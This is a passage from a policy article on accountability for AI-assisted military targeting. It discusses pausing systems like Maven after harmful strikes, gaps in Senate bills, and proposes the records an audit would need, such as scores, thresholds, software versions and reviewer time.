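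A narrower pause would meet some of these objections. After a strike like the one in Minab, the military could keep using Maven but block every building file that lacks recent confirmation of how the building is used. After a strike on a wrongly identified person, it could suspend approvals based on the same score or phone data and return to full manual review. An outside body could decide whether the evidence of harm is credible, so that neither the enemy nor the responsible unit controls when a pause begins. Human Rights Watch's moratorium would go much further by stopping the use of AI as a basis for targeting decisions before any particular failure.

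None of the Senate bills that Just Security reviewed would require an investigation of AI's role in a harmful strike, or an assessment of the likely harm to civilians before the military starts using a system. The incident reports the bills require would mostly cover technical failures. A program that correctly displays a wrong database entry has not failed technically, so a strike like the one in Minab might not count as an AI incident.

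### The records an inquiry would need

An auditor can reconstruct a decision only if the system saved what the reviewer saw at the time. Several of the bills address this. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what the records should contain. The following table lists a suggested minimum for those records.

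| Record | For a building | For a person |
|---|---|---|
| Source dates | The newest image, and the last time someone confirmed the building's use | The latest evidence of the person's role, and the last confirmation of identity and location |
| Score and threshold | Why the software flagged the building, and the cut-off then in force | The person's score, its main causes, and the cut-off then in force |
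| Software version | The program and the databases it searched | The program and the examples it learned from |
| Reviewer | Who confirmed the military use, and from what evidence | Who confirmed membership or participation, and who confirmed identity |
| Time spent | Time on the file, and whether the reviewer opened the images | Time on the file, and whether the reviewer opened the underlying intelligence |
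| Casualty estimate | Expected occupants at that hour, and any warning | Expected companions, relatives and neighbours, and how recently anyone checked |
| Objections | Any note that the use had changed | Any note that the phone or the person might be wrong |

The record must include the threshold because a score means little without it. If officers lowered the threshold from 80 to 70, a person with a score of 75 would become a candidate without doing anything new. An auditor who saw only the score would miss that the person was listed because of the decision to lower the threshold.

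The software version matters because engineers retrain and replace models. If they overwrite the old model, nobody can rerun it to find out why it flagged a school, so the record should keep the original inputs and output. A newer model's explanation may sound convincing without describing how the old one worked.

The time a reviewer spends on each file is useful evidence but easy to misread. An officer can leave a file open during lunch, and an experienced analyst may need only two minutes to reject an obvious error. Auditors should compare the time with what the reviewer opened, and look for patterns across files. If one officer approved 90 files in half an hour, an average of 20 seconds each, that officer did not independently examine the evidence, whatever the written procedure required.

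The records should include recommendations that reviewers rejected and strikes that seemed successful. Without the rejections, an auditor cannot tell whether reviewers ever prevent a strike. Investigators who look only at strikes reported by families or journalists will miss victims nobody outside the area has heard about. An inspector could instead draw a random sample of strikes each month and check the evidence behind each one.

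Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this secret, because a published file could expose an informant or show an enemy how to avoid detection. Inspectors and members of congressional committees with security clearance could still read the full file, and a separate office could hold a copy that the unit responsible for the strike cannot edit. Relatives could receive a shorter account of whether the attackers hit the place or person they intended, why they believed it was a lawful target, and whether they still believe it.
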